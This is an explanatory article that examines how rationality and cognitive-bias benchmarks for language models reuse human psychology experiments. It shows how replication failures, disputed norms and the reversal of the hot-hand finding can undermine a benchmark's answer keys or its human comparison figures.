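# Do rationality benchmarks for language models inherit disputed findings from human bias research?

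## What does it mean to test a language model for human biases?

Heuristics-and-biases research is a branch of psychology that studies the mental shortcuts people use in judgment by examining the systematic errors those shortcuts are said to cause. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began it in the early 1970s, and its short puzzles about hospitals, bank tellers and coin tosses influenced medicine, law and economics. In recent years, researchers have given such puzzles to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and reported that the models show cognitive biases, meaning systematic departures from a standard of good judgment or choice. Prejudice against social groups is a different kind of bias, with a separate literature.

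Some findings of human bias did not reappear when other psychologists repeated the experiments, and later work overturned others. In several cases, critics argue that the answer psychologists marked as wrong was right. A benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule) may have taken its questions from any of these studies. Whether that undermines a model's score depends on what the dispute is about and what the score is meant to measure.

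### From an answer to an error

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave 95 undergraduates this problem. A town has two hospitals. The larger delivers about 45 babies a day and the smaller about 15. About half of all babies are boys, but the share varies from day to day. For a year, each hospital records the days on which more than 60 percent of its newborns are boys. Which hospital records more such days? Twenty-one students picked the larger hospital, 21 picked the smaller, and 53 said the numbers would be about the same.

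To call this pattern of answers an error, a psychologist needs a norm, a rule for deciding which answer is right. The norm here is sampling theory, which predicts that small samples stray from the average more than large ones do. If each birth is like the toss of a fair coin, the smaller hospital has more than 60 percent boys on about 55 days a year and the larger on about 25. The right answer is therefore the smaller hospital, and 74 of the 95 students missed it.

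Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how probable a sample is by how closely it resembles the population it came from, a shortcut they named representativeness. On this account, people ignore the size of the hospital because a day with 60 percent boys resembles "half boys" equally well in either one.

A critic can dispute the answers, the norm or the explanation without disputing the other two. Researchers have changed their judgment of human reasoning before. Lejarraga and Hertwig recall that a 1967 review of more than 160 experiments found probability theory a good basis for models of how people make inferences. Seven years later, Tversky and Kahneman rejected that conclusion.

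In *Cognitive bias in large language models*, the philosopher David Thorstad describes a further shift, from studying biases as evidence of particular shortcuts to studying them for their own sake, whatever process caused them. Biases could serve as evidence because each shortcut produced characteristic errors. Tests of language models mostly follow the later approach. They measure errors, often with little evidence about the process that produced them.

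### How a language model takes part

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue a text it is given. It works in small steps. For the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Qian and He (2026), in *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, write the probability of a whole response as the product of these steps. For a response of three tokens to a prompt x, that is

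P(response | x) = P(token 1 | x) × P(token 2 | x, token 1) × P(token 3 | x, tokens 1 and 2).

A language model takes part in the hospital experiment by receiving the problem as a prompt and producing a continuation from which the researcher can read off an answer. A percentage for a model may therefore be a share of repeated runs or of differently worded items, whereas for people it is a share of participants. The same model can also answer one version of a problem and then the other with no memory of the first, which is awkward to arrange with students. Many benchmarks use this for a paired test in which one version contains a bias trigger, the other does not, and the score is the difference between the two answers.

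In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the usual reason to expect human biases in a language model: human writing is full of these shortcuts, and a model that learns its patterns may pick them up. This is plausible but has to be tested. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) warns that many psychological tasks carry assumptions and cultural context that do not transfer cleanly to machines, and that the task may already be in a model's training text.

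### Three claims from one score

Researchers draw three conclusions from these experiments, each of which needs its own evidence: that the model departs from a norm, that it resembles people, and that it is unsafe or misaligned. They often draw all three in one paper. Huang and colleagues, for example, define bias as systematic deviation from correct answers. They describe a model whose estimates rise after it sees an irrelevant high number as "mirroring the human anchoring effect". They also warn that the shifts they measured on judgment problems, between 2.7 and 7.7 percentage points in three models, could distort medical triage and financial forecasting.

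The claim about the norm doesn't depend on human results. A model that answered "about the same" to the hospital problem would be wrong even if no student had ever been asked it.

The human-likeness claim is the reverse case, because it depends on a true account of what people do. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote essays for or against Vladimir Putin and then shifted its stated opinion of him to match. The result is interesting because people are known for something similar. Without the human effect there would be little to report, since the experiment has no correct opinion of Putin to score against. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, make the stronger claim that models amplify a broader class of human social and cognitive biases. That claim depends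 on the size of the human biases, since the models' biases must be larger.

A model can also depart from a norm for reasons other than copying people. Huang and colleagues found that their three models chose the first-listed option in opinion questions 77 to 79 percent of the time, against a chance rate of about 37 percent, and they attributed this family of biases to how developers train models. Even when a model gives the same answer as people to one wording of a classic problem, that is fairly weak evidence that it thinks like them. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small changes of wording that greatly changed a question's meaning. The models' responses then differed from people's, even for CENTAUR, which its developers had trained specifically on data from psychology experiments.

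The third claim is the hardest to support with a score. *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests six models on bar-exam questions and on 240 items from classic reasoning tasks, and lists "Implications for Alignment and Safety" among its contributions. To show that errors on such tasks make a model dangerous, researchers have to show that the same behaviour occurs in real use and does harm there. Showing that the model is misaligned takes further evidence. Qian and He distinguish a model that has learned the wrong values from one that has learned the right values but fails to produce the answers that serve them best. A wrong answer about hospitals looks much more like the second case than the first, and it may be neither.

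### Where a dispute can do damage

An invented test item shows how a problem with a human finding can affect a model's score. In one version, a man has paid £60 for a concert ticket that he cannot resell, and on the night he has a heavy cold. The model has to advise him whether to go. The other version is identical except that he got the ticket free. The item tests for the sunk-cost effect, in which money already spent that cannot be recovered sways a decision. The answer key, the response the benchmark counts as unbiased, is to give the same advice in both versions, because the £60 is gone whether or not he goes.

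Suppose that in the original study the share of people who sent the man to the concert was 30 percentage points higher when he had paid. A model, run a hundred times on each version, sends him 60 times when he has paid and 45 times when he has not, a gap of 15 points. Measured against the human figure of 30 points, the model's sunk-cost bias on the benchmark is half the size.

Suppose a critic objects that paying £60 shows that a man badly wants to hear this concert, while having a free ticket does not. The price is evidence of how much he would enjoy the evening, so the advice can reasonably differ. If the critic is right, the answer key is wrong, and nobody can tell how many of the model's 15 points are error, or whether any are. Fixing this requires rewriting the item so that both men are equally keen, because repeating the study on ten thousand more people would leave the same flaw.

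Suppose instead that the answer key is correct, but a larger study of people finds a gap of 10 points, not 30. The model's gap of 15 is still an error, but the model has gone from half as biased as people to 1.5 times as biased, although nothing about it has changed. Human results on the hospital problem are unstable in this way. Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021) report in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* that the share of correct answers ranges from 0 to 85 percent across studies, which earlier researchers attributed to differences in wording and participants. A model that is right half the time would do better than the students in some of these studies and worse in others, even though the correct answer is the smaller hospital in all of them.

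The last possibility changes what the score can be taken to mean but leaves every number in place. Suppose new experiments show that the human gap vanishes when people answer in private, because they had mainly wanted not to look wasteful. The answer key, the comparison figure (for answers given in public) and the model's 15 points would all still stand. But anyone who had taken those points to mean that the model would keep funding a failing project was relying on an explanation of the human effect that no longer holds.

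*Position* (2025) extends this last worry to human tests in general. Researchers calibrate psychological tests on a defined human population, and the tests can stop measuring the same thing outside it. The paper compares using them on AI to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, and recommends that researchers stop evaluating AI with human tests. This seems right as a warning about claims of human-likeness. It has much less force against the claim that an answer is wrong, because the arithmetic in the two hospitals problem is the same for people and models.

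### Four kinds of dispute

Psychologists use "didn't hold up" to describe different problems with a finding, and which part of a benchmark is at risk depends on the problem.

A study fails to replicate when somebody repeats it with new participants and does not find the effect. This is common. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers repeats of 274 positive claims from papers published from 2009 to 2018, of which 151 (55 percent) were statistically significant in the original direction. A set of older, classic findings on judgment and choice did somewhat better. In *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, Li and Feldman (2025) repeated 17 problems on how people sort money into separate mental accounts, with about 500 participants for each, and found support for 11, mixed support for three and none for three. A failure to replicate undermines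 the human figure that a model is compared with, and therefore any claim that the model errs as people do. It does not affect the answer key, because an answer can be wrong even if people seldom give it.

An effect may also reappear at a smaller size than first reported. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* points out that some shrinkage is to be expected when researchers repeat only positive results. A study that found a large effect probably did so partly by luck, and the repeat will not have the same luck. This shrinkage affects only claims that compare sizes, such as that a model is "more biased than people".

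A reversal goes further than either, because the new work overturns the original conclusion. For example, earlier studies reported that people judge an outcome more likely when it belongs to a larger category. *Category size bias* describes new studies that corrected problems in the earlier methods. The effect shrank or disappeared, and in one study it ran significantly the other way. The answer key is still right in this case, since the size of the category still should not matter. A reversal is more harmful to a benchmark when it shows that the key was wrong. If the original researchers miscalculated the right answer, the people they marked as biased were correct, and a test that copies their key will mark a correct model as biased too.

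Researchers can agree on what people answered and still disagree about the norm that decides whether the answer was bad. Since the 1990s, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has led a countermovement to Tversky and Kahneman, arguing among other things that their norms are too narrow. This dispute bears directly on which answers a benchmark should count as correct. Alsagheer and colleagues summarise it fairly, including the view that such norms should not be universal standards, but they still grade their models against fixed correct answers. Fixed answers may be defensible for a given item, but they have to be justified for that item rather than by a general appeal to "rationality".

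### If a human did it

Thorstad notes that on many views language models are not yet subject to norms of any kind, because they may lack consciousness, unified agency or real understanding of a norm. The proposed definition avoids this problem by counting something as a cognitive bias in a model if it would be a cognitive bias in a human. Suppose people see a list of 19 famous actresses and 20 less famous male actors and recall more women than men. If that is a bias in them, the same answer from a model in similar conditions is a bias in the model.

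Under this definition, any argument that the human response was reasonable is also an argument that the model's response was reasonable. Thorstad uses such arguments to defend models against several charges of bias. The definition can also count against models. In a blog post, *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), Thorstad accepts that models change their choices when only the description of the options changes, and that this is undesirable. If models were subject to quite different norms from ours, he says, there would never have been much reason to look for human biases in them.

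However, the definition counts a model's response as a bias if it would be one in a human, even if no human responds that way. The response therefore still counts as a bias if the human finding fails to replicate, but not if the norm it violates is successfully challenged.

Huang and colleagues define bias as deviation from a computable correct answer, without mentioning people. But on their judgment problems, they count an answer as accurate when it matches the model's own answer to the version without the trigger. This scoring assumes that the trigger should make no difference, a norm taken from the human experiment.

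## How do the main benchmarks turn a human experiment into a score?

In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz tested GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT, on a set of experiments from cognitive psychology. Later that year, Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski reported that human-like intuitive errors had emerged in large language models and then disappeared in ChatGPT. The models in both studies are now obsolete, but researchers still use the same method. They rewrite an experiment as text, collect a model's answers and compare them with a reference point.

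The main benchmarks differ in what they compare a model's result with. Some use people's results, some use an answer fixed in advance, and some use the model's own answer to another version of the question. A dispute about a human finding can make a score less valid only if it affects the comparison that score uses.

### Scores set against people

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) takes ten measures of behaviour from seven experiments and applies them to 35 models. Three of the experiments are slot-machine games. The other four involve drawing balls from urns, planning a two-stage journey, choosing between money now and more money later, and inflating a balloon that may burst.

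In one version of the urn experiment, somebody spins a wheel with six sections marked F and four marked J to choose an urn, then draws a red ball from it. Urn F holds eight red balls and two blue ones, and urn J holds two red and eight blue. The task is to estimate the probability that the ball came from urn F. Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should change a belief, multiplies the odds from the wheel (6 to 4, or 1.5) by how many times more likely a red ball is from urn F than from urn J (0.8 against 0.2, or 4). This gives odds of 6 to 1, a probability of about 0.86.

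The performance score is one minus the distance from that answer, so a model that says 0.70 gets 0.84. The behavioural measures come from many such answers. They estimate how much weight the model gives to the wheel and how much to the ball:

log(stated odds) = β0 + β1 × log(odds from the wheel) + β2 × log(odds from the ball)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule exactly has weights β1 and β2 of 1. People on average have weights below 1, so they underuse both sources of information.

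Coda-Forno and colleagues then rescale every measure so that a random answerer scores 0 and the average person scores 1. On the behavioural measures, a score of 1 therefore means that a model matches the average person, who may not be correct. Suppose that people's average weight on the ball is 0.6 and a random answerer's is 0. A model that follows Bayes' rule exactly would then score about 1.7. That score would show that the model differs from the average person, but not that it is right.

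GPT-4 and Claude-1 reached human-level performance on five of the six tasks that had a performance score, but none of the seven best-known models behaved like people on most of the behavioural measures. In one slot-machine game, nearly all of them earned more than people while exploring less. Two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 earned the same in the balloon game despite opposite attitudes to risk. Coda-Forno and colleagues chose these experiments partly because psychologists had validated them over many years. They accept that nobody has shown that the tasks predict what language models do elsewhere.

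In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) also compare models with people, but they call what they measure rationality. Their benchmark covers six domains and reuses many human questionnaires, problems and games.

| Domain | Scales on which the model describes or rates itself | Problems and games |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | Self-Reflection and Insight Scale; Emotion Regulation Questionnaire; Need for Cognition scale | None |
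| Cognitive science | Rational-Experiential Inventory; Critical Thinking Disposition Scale; Actively Open-Minded Thinking scale; bias blind spot | Cognitive Reflection Test; inductive, deductive, causal, defeasible and scientific reasoning; card-selection problems; belief bias; hindsight bias; illusion of control; regret aversion |
| Decision-making | Decision Style Scale; better-than-average effect | Availability; base-rate neglect; confirmation bias; conjunction fallacy; covariation detection; denominator neglect; framing; probability matching; outcome bias |
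| Economics | Domain-Specific Risk Attitude Scale; Risk Propensity Scale | Overconfidence; loss aversion; time preference; endowment effect; gambler's fallacy; mental accounting; regression to the mean; sunk costs |
| Game theory | None | Second-price auction; beauty contest; one-off and finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma and public goods games |
| Collective rationality | None | Infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma; battle of the sexes; minimum effort; stag hunt; group answers to knowledge and mathematics questions |

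Zhou and colleagues convert each result to a scale from 0 (least rational) to 1 (most rational) and compare it with a human figure from published studies, whose participants did not take part in this benchmark. No human figure was available for the second-price auction, so that comparison is missing.

The scale hides a large difference between the items, because only some have a right answer. A problem from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, describes a patch of lily pads that doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, then asks when it covered half the lake. The tempting answer is day 24, but the right answer is day 47 regardless of how people respond. The psychology questionnaires have no right answers. The prompt asks the model to act like a survey participant and to say how far it agrees with statements such as "I frequently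 examine my feelings". Agreement raises its rationality score. It is unclear why agreeing should count as good performance by a language model, and the human studies that validated the questionnaire cannot settle this.

In the cognitive science domain, people score 0.58 overall, GPT-4o 0.68 and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 0.77. These totals are unweighted averages of 17 results, so a model's self-described open-mindedness counts as much as its accuracy on problems like the lily-pad one. On those problems, people score 0.21 and both models score 1.00. On the illusion of control, the tendency to overrate one's influence over events, people score 0.59, GPT-4o 0.50 and o1 0. All six models in the comparison score 0, 0.5 or 1 on that bias, which suggests that the benchmark tests it with about two questions.

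Results in the other domains are mixed. All the models rate themselves as more rational decision-makers than people rate themselves. Most score below people in the game theory domain, where the human score is 0.72 and rationality means playing the theoretical equilibrium. Almost all score above people in the games of cooperation and coordination. Whether models appear more rational than humans therefore depends on the domain, and the comparison in each domain relies on human data collected by other researchers.

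### Scores set against the model's own answers

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, use no figures from human subjects. They tested 20 models released in 2024 for 30 biases. To choose the biases, they started from a chart of 188, counted how many management publications mentioned each one, and kept the most discussed that they could test. They did not require that the experiments behind a bias had held up.

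The researchers wrote two templates for each bias, a control and a treatment, which together form a paired test. GPT-4o filled the gaps in the templates with details from 200 management scenarios. Each combination of scenario and bias had five versions, for a total of 30,000 tests. A manual check of 300 tests found three with flaws that could affect the logic.

The framing test gives the model a percentage and asks for a rating from 1 to 7. Suppose that a purchasing manager reads that a supplier delivers 90 percent of its orders on time. In the other version, the supplier delivers 10 percent of its orders late. The general formula for the score is

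score = k × (|a1 − y1| − |a2 − y2|) / max(|a1 − y1|, |a2 − y2|)

where a1 and a2 are the answers to the control and the treatment, y1 and y2 are reference points from which the test measures them, and k is 1 or −1, depending on the order of the options. In the form that Malberg and colleagues use most often, this reduces to

score = k × (a1 − a2) / max(a1, a2).

If the model rates the supplier 6 in the first version and 4 in the second, and k is 1, the score is (6 − 4) / 6, or 0.33. Scores run from −1 to 1. Zero means no shift, and a positive score means a shift in the direction expected from the human bias. The same two-point gap gives a higher score when the ratings are lower, so ratings of 3 and 1 give 0.67.

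On average, the models scored 0.41 for framing, 0.39 for anchoring and 0.54 for information bias, the tendency to ask for information that cannot change a decision. Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some models. Two averages were strongly negative because the models tended to prefer change to the status quo, and to sell investments that had lost value and keep those that had gained.

Malberg and colleagues also scored a program that picks options at random. Its average for each bias was close to zero because shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. But when they averaged the sizes of the shifts regardless of direction, the random program scored 0.54 and the 20 models scored between 0.32 and 0.41. The size of a shift on its own is therefore weak evidence of bias, since a model that answers erratically can also produce large shifts.

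Under the answer key for most of these pairs, the changed detail should make no difference to the response. This is easy to defend in the supplier example, because "90 percent on time" and "10 percent late" describe the same record.

This scoring is much harder to defend in the test of risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when safety improves. The control describes a risky option and asks how likely the model is to take it. The treatment adds that a new regulation has reduced the risk. A model that goes from 40 to 60 percent gets (60 − 40) / 60, or 0.33 again, from the same formula. But a lower risk is a good reason to be more willing to take it, and Malberg and colleagues themselves mention that economists have explained risk compensation as rational behaviour. A new study of people would not fix this item, because the problem is that the answer key counts the change as bias.

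The bandwagon test has a milder version of the same fault. It presents two opinions and says which one the majority holds. In a medical example from Malberg and colleagues, the majority is most of a cardiologist's colleagues, and the opinions are about similar cases. The test has a second version that swaps the two opinions, and it counts the model as biased if it sides with the majority both times. But what most cardiologists think is evidence about how to treat a heart patient, and ignoring it would not usually be considered rational.

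In the planning test, by contrast, the changed detail is supposed to affect the answer. In the treatment, the model is given the amount by which similar projects overran, and it counts as biased if it barely changes its estimate. Someone therefore has to decide how much the estimate should change.

A few of the tests score answers against an outside standard. In the illusion-of-control test, the model supervises an activity that typically succeeds half the time and estimates its own chance of success. Any estimate above 50 percent counts as bias. Some versions add that the model is highly familiar with the activity. Familiarity is usually a reason to expect better-than-average results, so an estimate of 60 percent may be sensible.

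The loss-aversion test has an arithmetic error. The model chooses between a sure gain and a gamble with equal chances of winning λ times that amount or losing that amount, where λ is more than 2. Malberg and colleagues describe the gamble as more profitable on average, but with a sure gain of £100 and λ at 2.5, the gamble is worth £75 on average. It beats the sure gain only when λ is above 3, so for values between 2 and 3 the test can count choosing the sure gain as loss aversion even though it is the better choice.

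These faults carry over when other researchers reuse the items. CogBias, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, takes each of its four families of bias from an existing dataset. The judgment family comes from Malberg and colleagues. The other three cover the effect of order when a model compares texts, the tendency to choose the first option in a list, and stereotypes in ambiguous social situations. The last of these therefore measures prejudice rather than cognitive bias.

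Huang and colleagues define bias as deviation from a computable correct answer, but on these judgment problems they score agreement with the model's own control answer. Malberg and colleagues print an anchoring item that shows the difference. A marketing manager at a telecommunications company must choose what level of budget, from 0 to 100 percent, to allocate to promoting a new service on social media. The treatment first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87 percent. Nothing in the item makes any level correct. By this measure, a model that picks 30 percent in both the control and the treatment is accurate, and so is a model that picks 90 percent in both, but a model that moves from 30 to 40 percent is not.

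Fewer tests in the judgment family have calculated answers than the definition suggests. Huang and colleagues give the results of Bayes' rule as an example of a computable answer, and say that the borrowed dataset covers the neglect of base rates, or how common something is. But none of the dataset's 30 tests is about base rates. The closest one tests conservatism, the tendency to revise beliefs too little, and it lists arguments for two alternatives without giving any probabilities to put into Bayes' rule.

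Huang and colleagues report headline shifts of up to 7.7 percentage points for the judgment family. The shifts have a minus sign, so answers were lower on average with the trigger than without it. These averages can hide larger effects, because shifts in opposite directions cancel. If one item has a high anchor and another has a low one, a model that follows both will raise one answer and lower the other.

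For the habit of choosing the first option, Huang and colleagues use a measure called position independence:

position independence = 1 − 2 × |share of first options chosen − 0.5|

This gives a perfect score of 1 to a model that picks the first option half the time. But many questions have more than two options, so a model unaffected by position would pick the first option about 37 percent of the time and score about 0.74. The raw first-option rates are easier to interpret, since all three models picked the first option far more often than chance.

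The results were clearer for the other two families. The order of the texts determined 30 percent of GPT-4o-mini's choices, 56 percent of Llama's and 66 percent of Qwen's. On ambiguous social questions, the three models chose "Cannot be determined", the answer scored as correct, 83 to 91 percent of the time.

The benchmark does not test every category of bias in the scheme behind it. The scheme lists eleven, including confirmation bias, availability and misperceptions of randomness such as the gambler's fallacy. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not cover the first two, and their score for the family that contains the third measures only order effects.

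### Scores set against an answer marked as biased

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) score responses against set criteria. They chose eight biases and, unlike Malberg and colleagues, left out effects that were "not yet robustly replicated". With psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios, filled each one in 25 ways and presented each version at five levels of detail. This produced 27,500 prompts for each model and setting, and 2.8 million responses from 45 models.

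The models answered freely in their own words. A program then looked for each answer option in the text, allowing for small differences in wording, and checked whether the words around it were favourable or unfavourable. It took the option with the highest score as the model's choice. Knipper and colleagues classify every choice as biased, unbiased or unrelated, and calculate

bias resistance = 1 − (biased answers / all answers).

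If 30 answers out of 100 are biased, 50 are unbiased and 20 are unrelated, the model's resistance is 0.70, because unrelated answers count the same as unbiased ones. The labels also don't depend on whether an answer is correct, so a wrong answer doesn't lower the score unless it is wrong in the way the bias predicts.

The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3 percent for the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Larger models generally resisted bias better, but Knipper and colleagues are inconsistent about how much. They write in their abstract that size can reduce bias in 39.5 percent of cases, and in their conclusion that it reduces bias by up to 39.5 percent. More detailed prompts increased resistance to some biases and decreased it for others. Average resistance to availability bias rose from 0.72 to 0.87 between the first and fourth levels of detail. Resistance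 to overattribution, which means explaining behaviour by character when circumstances may be the cause, fell from 0.67 to 0.52 between the first and third.

The score uses no human data, so its validity depends on the labels, which vary in quality. The framing example offers two equally qualified surgeons, one with an 11 percent mortality rate and the other with an 83 percent success rate. The first surgeon's patients survive 89 percent of the time, so choosing the second is a mistake. This answer key is firmer than the one in the paired framing test, because one of the options is actually worse.

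The example for representativeness is much weaker. One of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist. One wears overalls and boots, the other dress trousers and a shirt, and the question is which is the therapist. Knipper and colleagues count the person in the shirt as the biased choice, reasoning that either is equally likely to be the therapist. But if electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, Bayes' rule makes the person in the shirt more likely to be the therapist.

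An item from the test itself has the same difficulty. Google's Gemma 2 had to choose who was more likely to be a photographer: formally dressed James, casually dressed Benjamin, or either one. It chose Benjamin. Its explanation linked his designer shirt and tattoos to creative work, with the caveat that the link was not definite. Knipper and colleagues mark this answer as biased and "It could be either" as unbiased. Gemma's answer is defensible because the question was about likelihood, though one can object to judging people by their tattoos, and an employer certainly should not do it.

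Representativeness has some of the lowest resistance scores in the benchmark, with averages between 0.40 and 0.51 at the five levels of detail. The marking scheme may cause some of this apparent weakness, but how much is unknown.

### What each score depends on

Several of the benchmarks mix methods, so the entries below describe groups of items within each one.

| Benchmark | External answer key | Human comparison figure | Consistency with the model's own answers |
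|---|---|---|---|
| CogBench, by Coda-Forno and colleagues | For some performance scores, such as the urn task | Yes, for every rescaled score | No |
| 30 biases, by Malberg and colleagues | In a few tests, such as illusion of control | No | Yes, in most tests |
| Eight biases, by Knipper and colleagues | Yes, a label for every answer option | No | No |
| Rationality Check!, by Zhou and colleagues | Yes, for most problems and games; questionnaires use a fixed rule about which replies are rational | Yes, for all claims about doing better or worse than people | In a few tests, such as the endowment effect |
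| CogBias, by Huang and colleagues | For social questions and for accuracy in comparing texts; the first-option rate uses a chance baseline | No | Yes, for judgment problems and order effects |

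## Does the reversal of the hot-hand finding make any answer key wrong?

Basketball players, coaches and fans have long believed in the hot hand, the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In 1985, the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky reported that they found no hot hand and that the belief in it was an illusion. This was the academic consensus for about thirty years, until two economists found a mistake in the statistics, corrected it, and found a hot hand in the same shots.

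If the fans were right about the hot hand, a test that marks their belief as a bias has the wrong answer key. But the hot hand is one of several beliefs about streaks that researchers test for, and the correction doesn't apply to all of them.

### The 1985 study

Gilovich and colleagues asked 100 basketball fans from Cornell and Stanford about an imaginary player who makes half of all shots. On average, the fans expected the player to make 61 percent of shots right after a hit and 42 percent after a miss.

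To find out whether real players shoot like this, the researchers studied professional games and free throws, and ran an experiment of their own. The experiment matters most, because in a game the defenders may guard a player more closely after a few hits, which can hide a hot hand. Twenty-six players from Cornell's men's and women's teams took shots from a distance at which they would make about half, and nearly all of them took 100.

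The researchers calculated each player's hit rate on shots that followed at least three hits in a row and on shots that followed at least three misses in a row. They assumed that the two rates should be equal, on average, for a player whose chance of scoring never changes. The rates averaged 49 percent after hits and 45 percent after misses. A gap that large would occur by chance about half the time, so they concluded that there was no hot hand and that the belief in it was "a powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion".

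Their explanation drew on what Tversky and Kahneman had called belief in the law of small numbers, the expectation that even a short sequence will look like the long-run average. Someone who expects random hits and misses to be well mixed will see an ordinary run of four hits as a sign of something special.

### Three coin flips

*Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2018), by the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo, shows that the mistake was to assume the two shares should be equal. In their simplest example, somebody flips a fair coin three times and, after every head, writes down the result of the next flip. Nearly everyone they asked about such cases thought that the share of heads among the written results must be a half, on average.

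There are eight possible sequences, all equally likely.

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Heads among those flips | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | – | – |
| TTH | 0 | – | – |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first two sequences leave nothing to write down. The average share over the other six is

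(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12,

or about 42 percent.

The table is consistent with a fair coin, since four of the eight flips that follow a head are heads. The lower figure comes from calculating the proportion of heads in each sequence's recorded flips and then averaging those proportions. HHH contributes two flips, both heads, but has the same weight in the average as HTT, which contributes only one, a tail. In an earlier draft, *Surprised by the Gambler’s and Hot Hand Fallacies?* (2016), Miller and Sanjurjo explain why this always pulls the average down. A sequence has many flips that follow a head only if it has many heads, and those heads tend to be adjacent. So the sequences with the most heads after heads are also the ones in which each flip gets the least weight.

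The bias generally shrinks as sequences get longer, but it grows with the length of the streak. In 100 flips of a fair coin, the share of heads among flips that follow five heads in a row averages only 35 percent.

The same arithmetic can make an unfair bet look fair. In a lottery that Miller and Sanjurjo describe, a ticket costs $5 and the seller flips a coin four times. The ticket pays $10 if more than half of the flips that follow a head are heads, and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are heads, or if no flip follows a head, the seller starts again. The ticket is worth $4, although it looks worth $5.

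The chance that the next flip is heads is still one half, even after a flip of heads. Only an average that a researcher calculates afterwards, in a particular way, falls below one half. The result is easy to misread as a claim that tails becomes more likely after heads. It was already causing confusion in 2015, when Gusfield wrote *Hot Hands, Streaks and Coin-flips* to correct errors in a *New York Times* article about it.

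### The shooting data, corrected

The 1985 test calculated its averages in that way, with players in place of sequences. If a player takes 100 shots with a constant 50 percent chance of hitting each one, the share of hits will on average be below 50 percent after three hits and above 50 percent after three misses, an expected gap of −8 percentage points. A group of players who shot equally well after hits and after misses would therefore show signs of a hot hand.

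Miller and Sanjurjo calculated the expected gap for each player from that player's hit rate and number of shots, and subtracted it from the observed gap. One player had no shots that followed three hits, but for the other 25, the average gap rose from 3 percentage points to 13, with a standard error of 4.7. Nineteen of them shot better after hits than after misses, and for five the difference was statistically significant on its own. A gap of 13 points is large, given that 12 points separated the best three-point shooter from the median one in the 2015–16 NBA season.

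They also ran a test that avoids the bias, and it led to the same conclusion. They shuffled each player's hits and misses into other possible orders and checked whether the real order was streakier than the shuffled ones. A repeat of the 1985 experiment used Olympic players, who took only 40 shots each, and there the correction changed the gap from −2 percentage points to about +18. Two other controlled experiments and the NBA's three-point contest gave corrected gaps of between 4 and 8 percentage points.

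This is a reversal in the full sense. The original data, properly analysed, point the other way.

### Are the fans right, then?

People could still be wrong about how big the hot hand is. In *The Hot-Hand Artifact for Dummies & Behavioral Scientists*, Simonsohn (2020) separates the 1985 study's claim that the hot hand is basically zero from its claim that people see more of it than there is. Simonsohn accepts that the correction undermines the first claim but still believes the second, partly because of two results in the original paper that the bias does not affect.

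One concerns free throws. Fans expected a player who makes 70 percent of free throws to make 74 percent after a hit and 66 percent after a miss, a gap of 8 points. The study looked at free throws in pairs, so only one shot in each pair followed another and there were no streaks to select. It found no gap, and later studies with far more data found a gap of 0 to 2 points.

The other result comes from bets that players in the Cornell experiment made before each shot on whether they would make it. The correlation between making one shot and betting on the next was 0.40, but the correlation between making one shot and making the next was only 0.05. To show how large 0.40 is, Simonsohn simulated a player who shoots like the worst shooter in the NBA after a miss and like the best after three hits. Even that player's shots had a correlation of only 0.17.

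Miller and Sanjurjo reply, in comments that Simonsohn prints, that bets reveal very little about the probabilities people have in mind. A player whose estimate rises from 49.9 to 50.1 percent might switch from betting on a miss to betting on a hit. Simonsohn answers that people don't bet in such an all-or-nothing way. Miller and Sanjurjo also object to the reading of the 1985 paper. They say that "overperceive" there meant seeing something that does not exist, so the discovery that the hot hand does exist refutes the paper's claim. The players' bets were also better than chance. According to Miller and Sanjurjo, players hit about 7 percentage points more often when the bettor had predicted a hit.

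A different criticism is that nobody knows how big the hot hand is. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, agree that the original method was biased and that not all shooting is random. But they find that the evidence in the Cornell data comes largely from one man, who missed 15 of 18 shots and then made 16 in a row. When they leave him out, only one of their eight tests on the whole group is significant, down from four.

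Ritzwoller and Romano also considered a scenario they regard as generous, in which half the players shoot about 4 percentage points better after three hits and 4 points worse after three misses. None of the four experiments they examined had a good chance of detecting this, so the data cannot establish either that the hot hand is large or that it is absent. Ritzwoller and Romano add that no existing measure of people's beliefs can be compared directly with the measures of real shooting.

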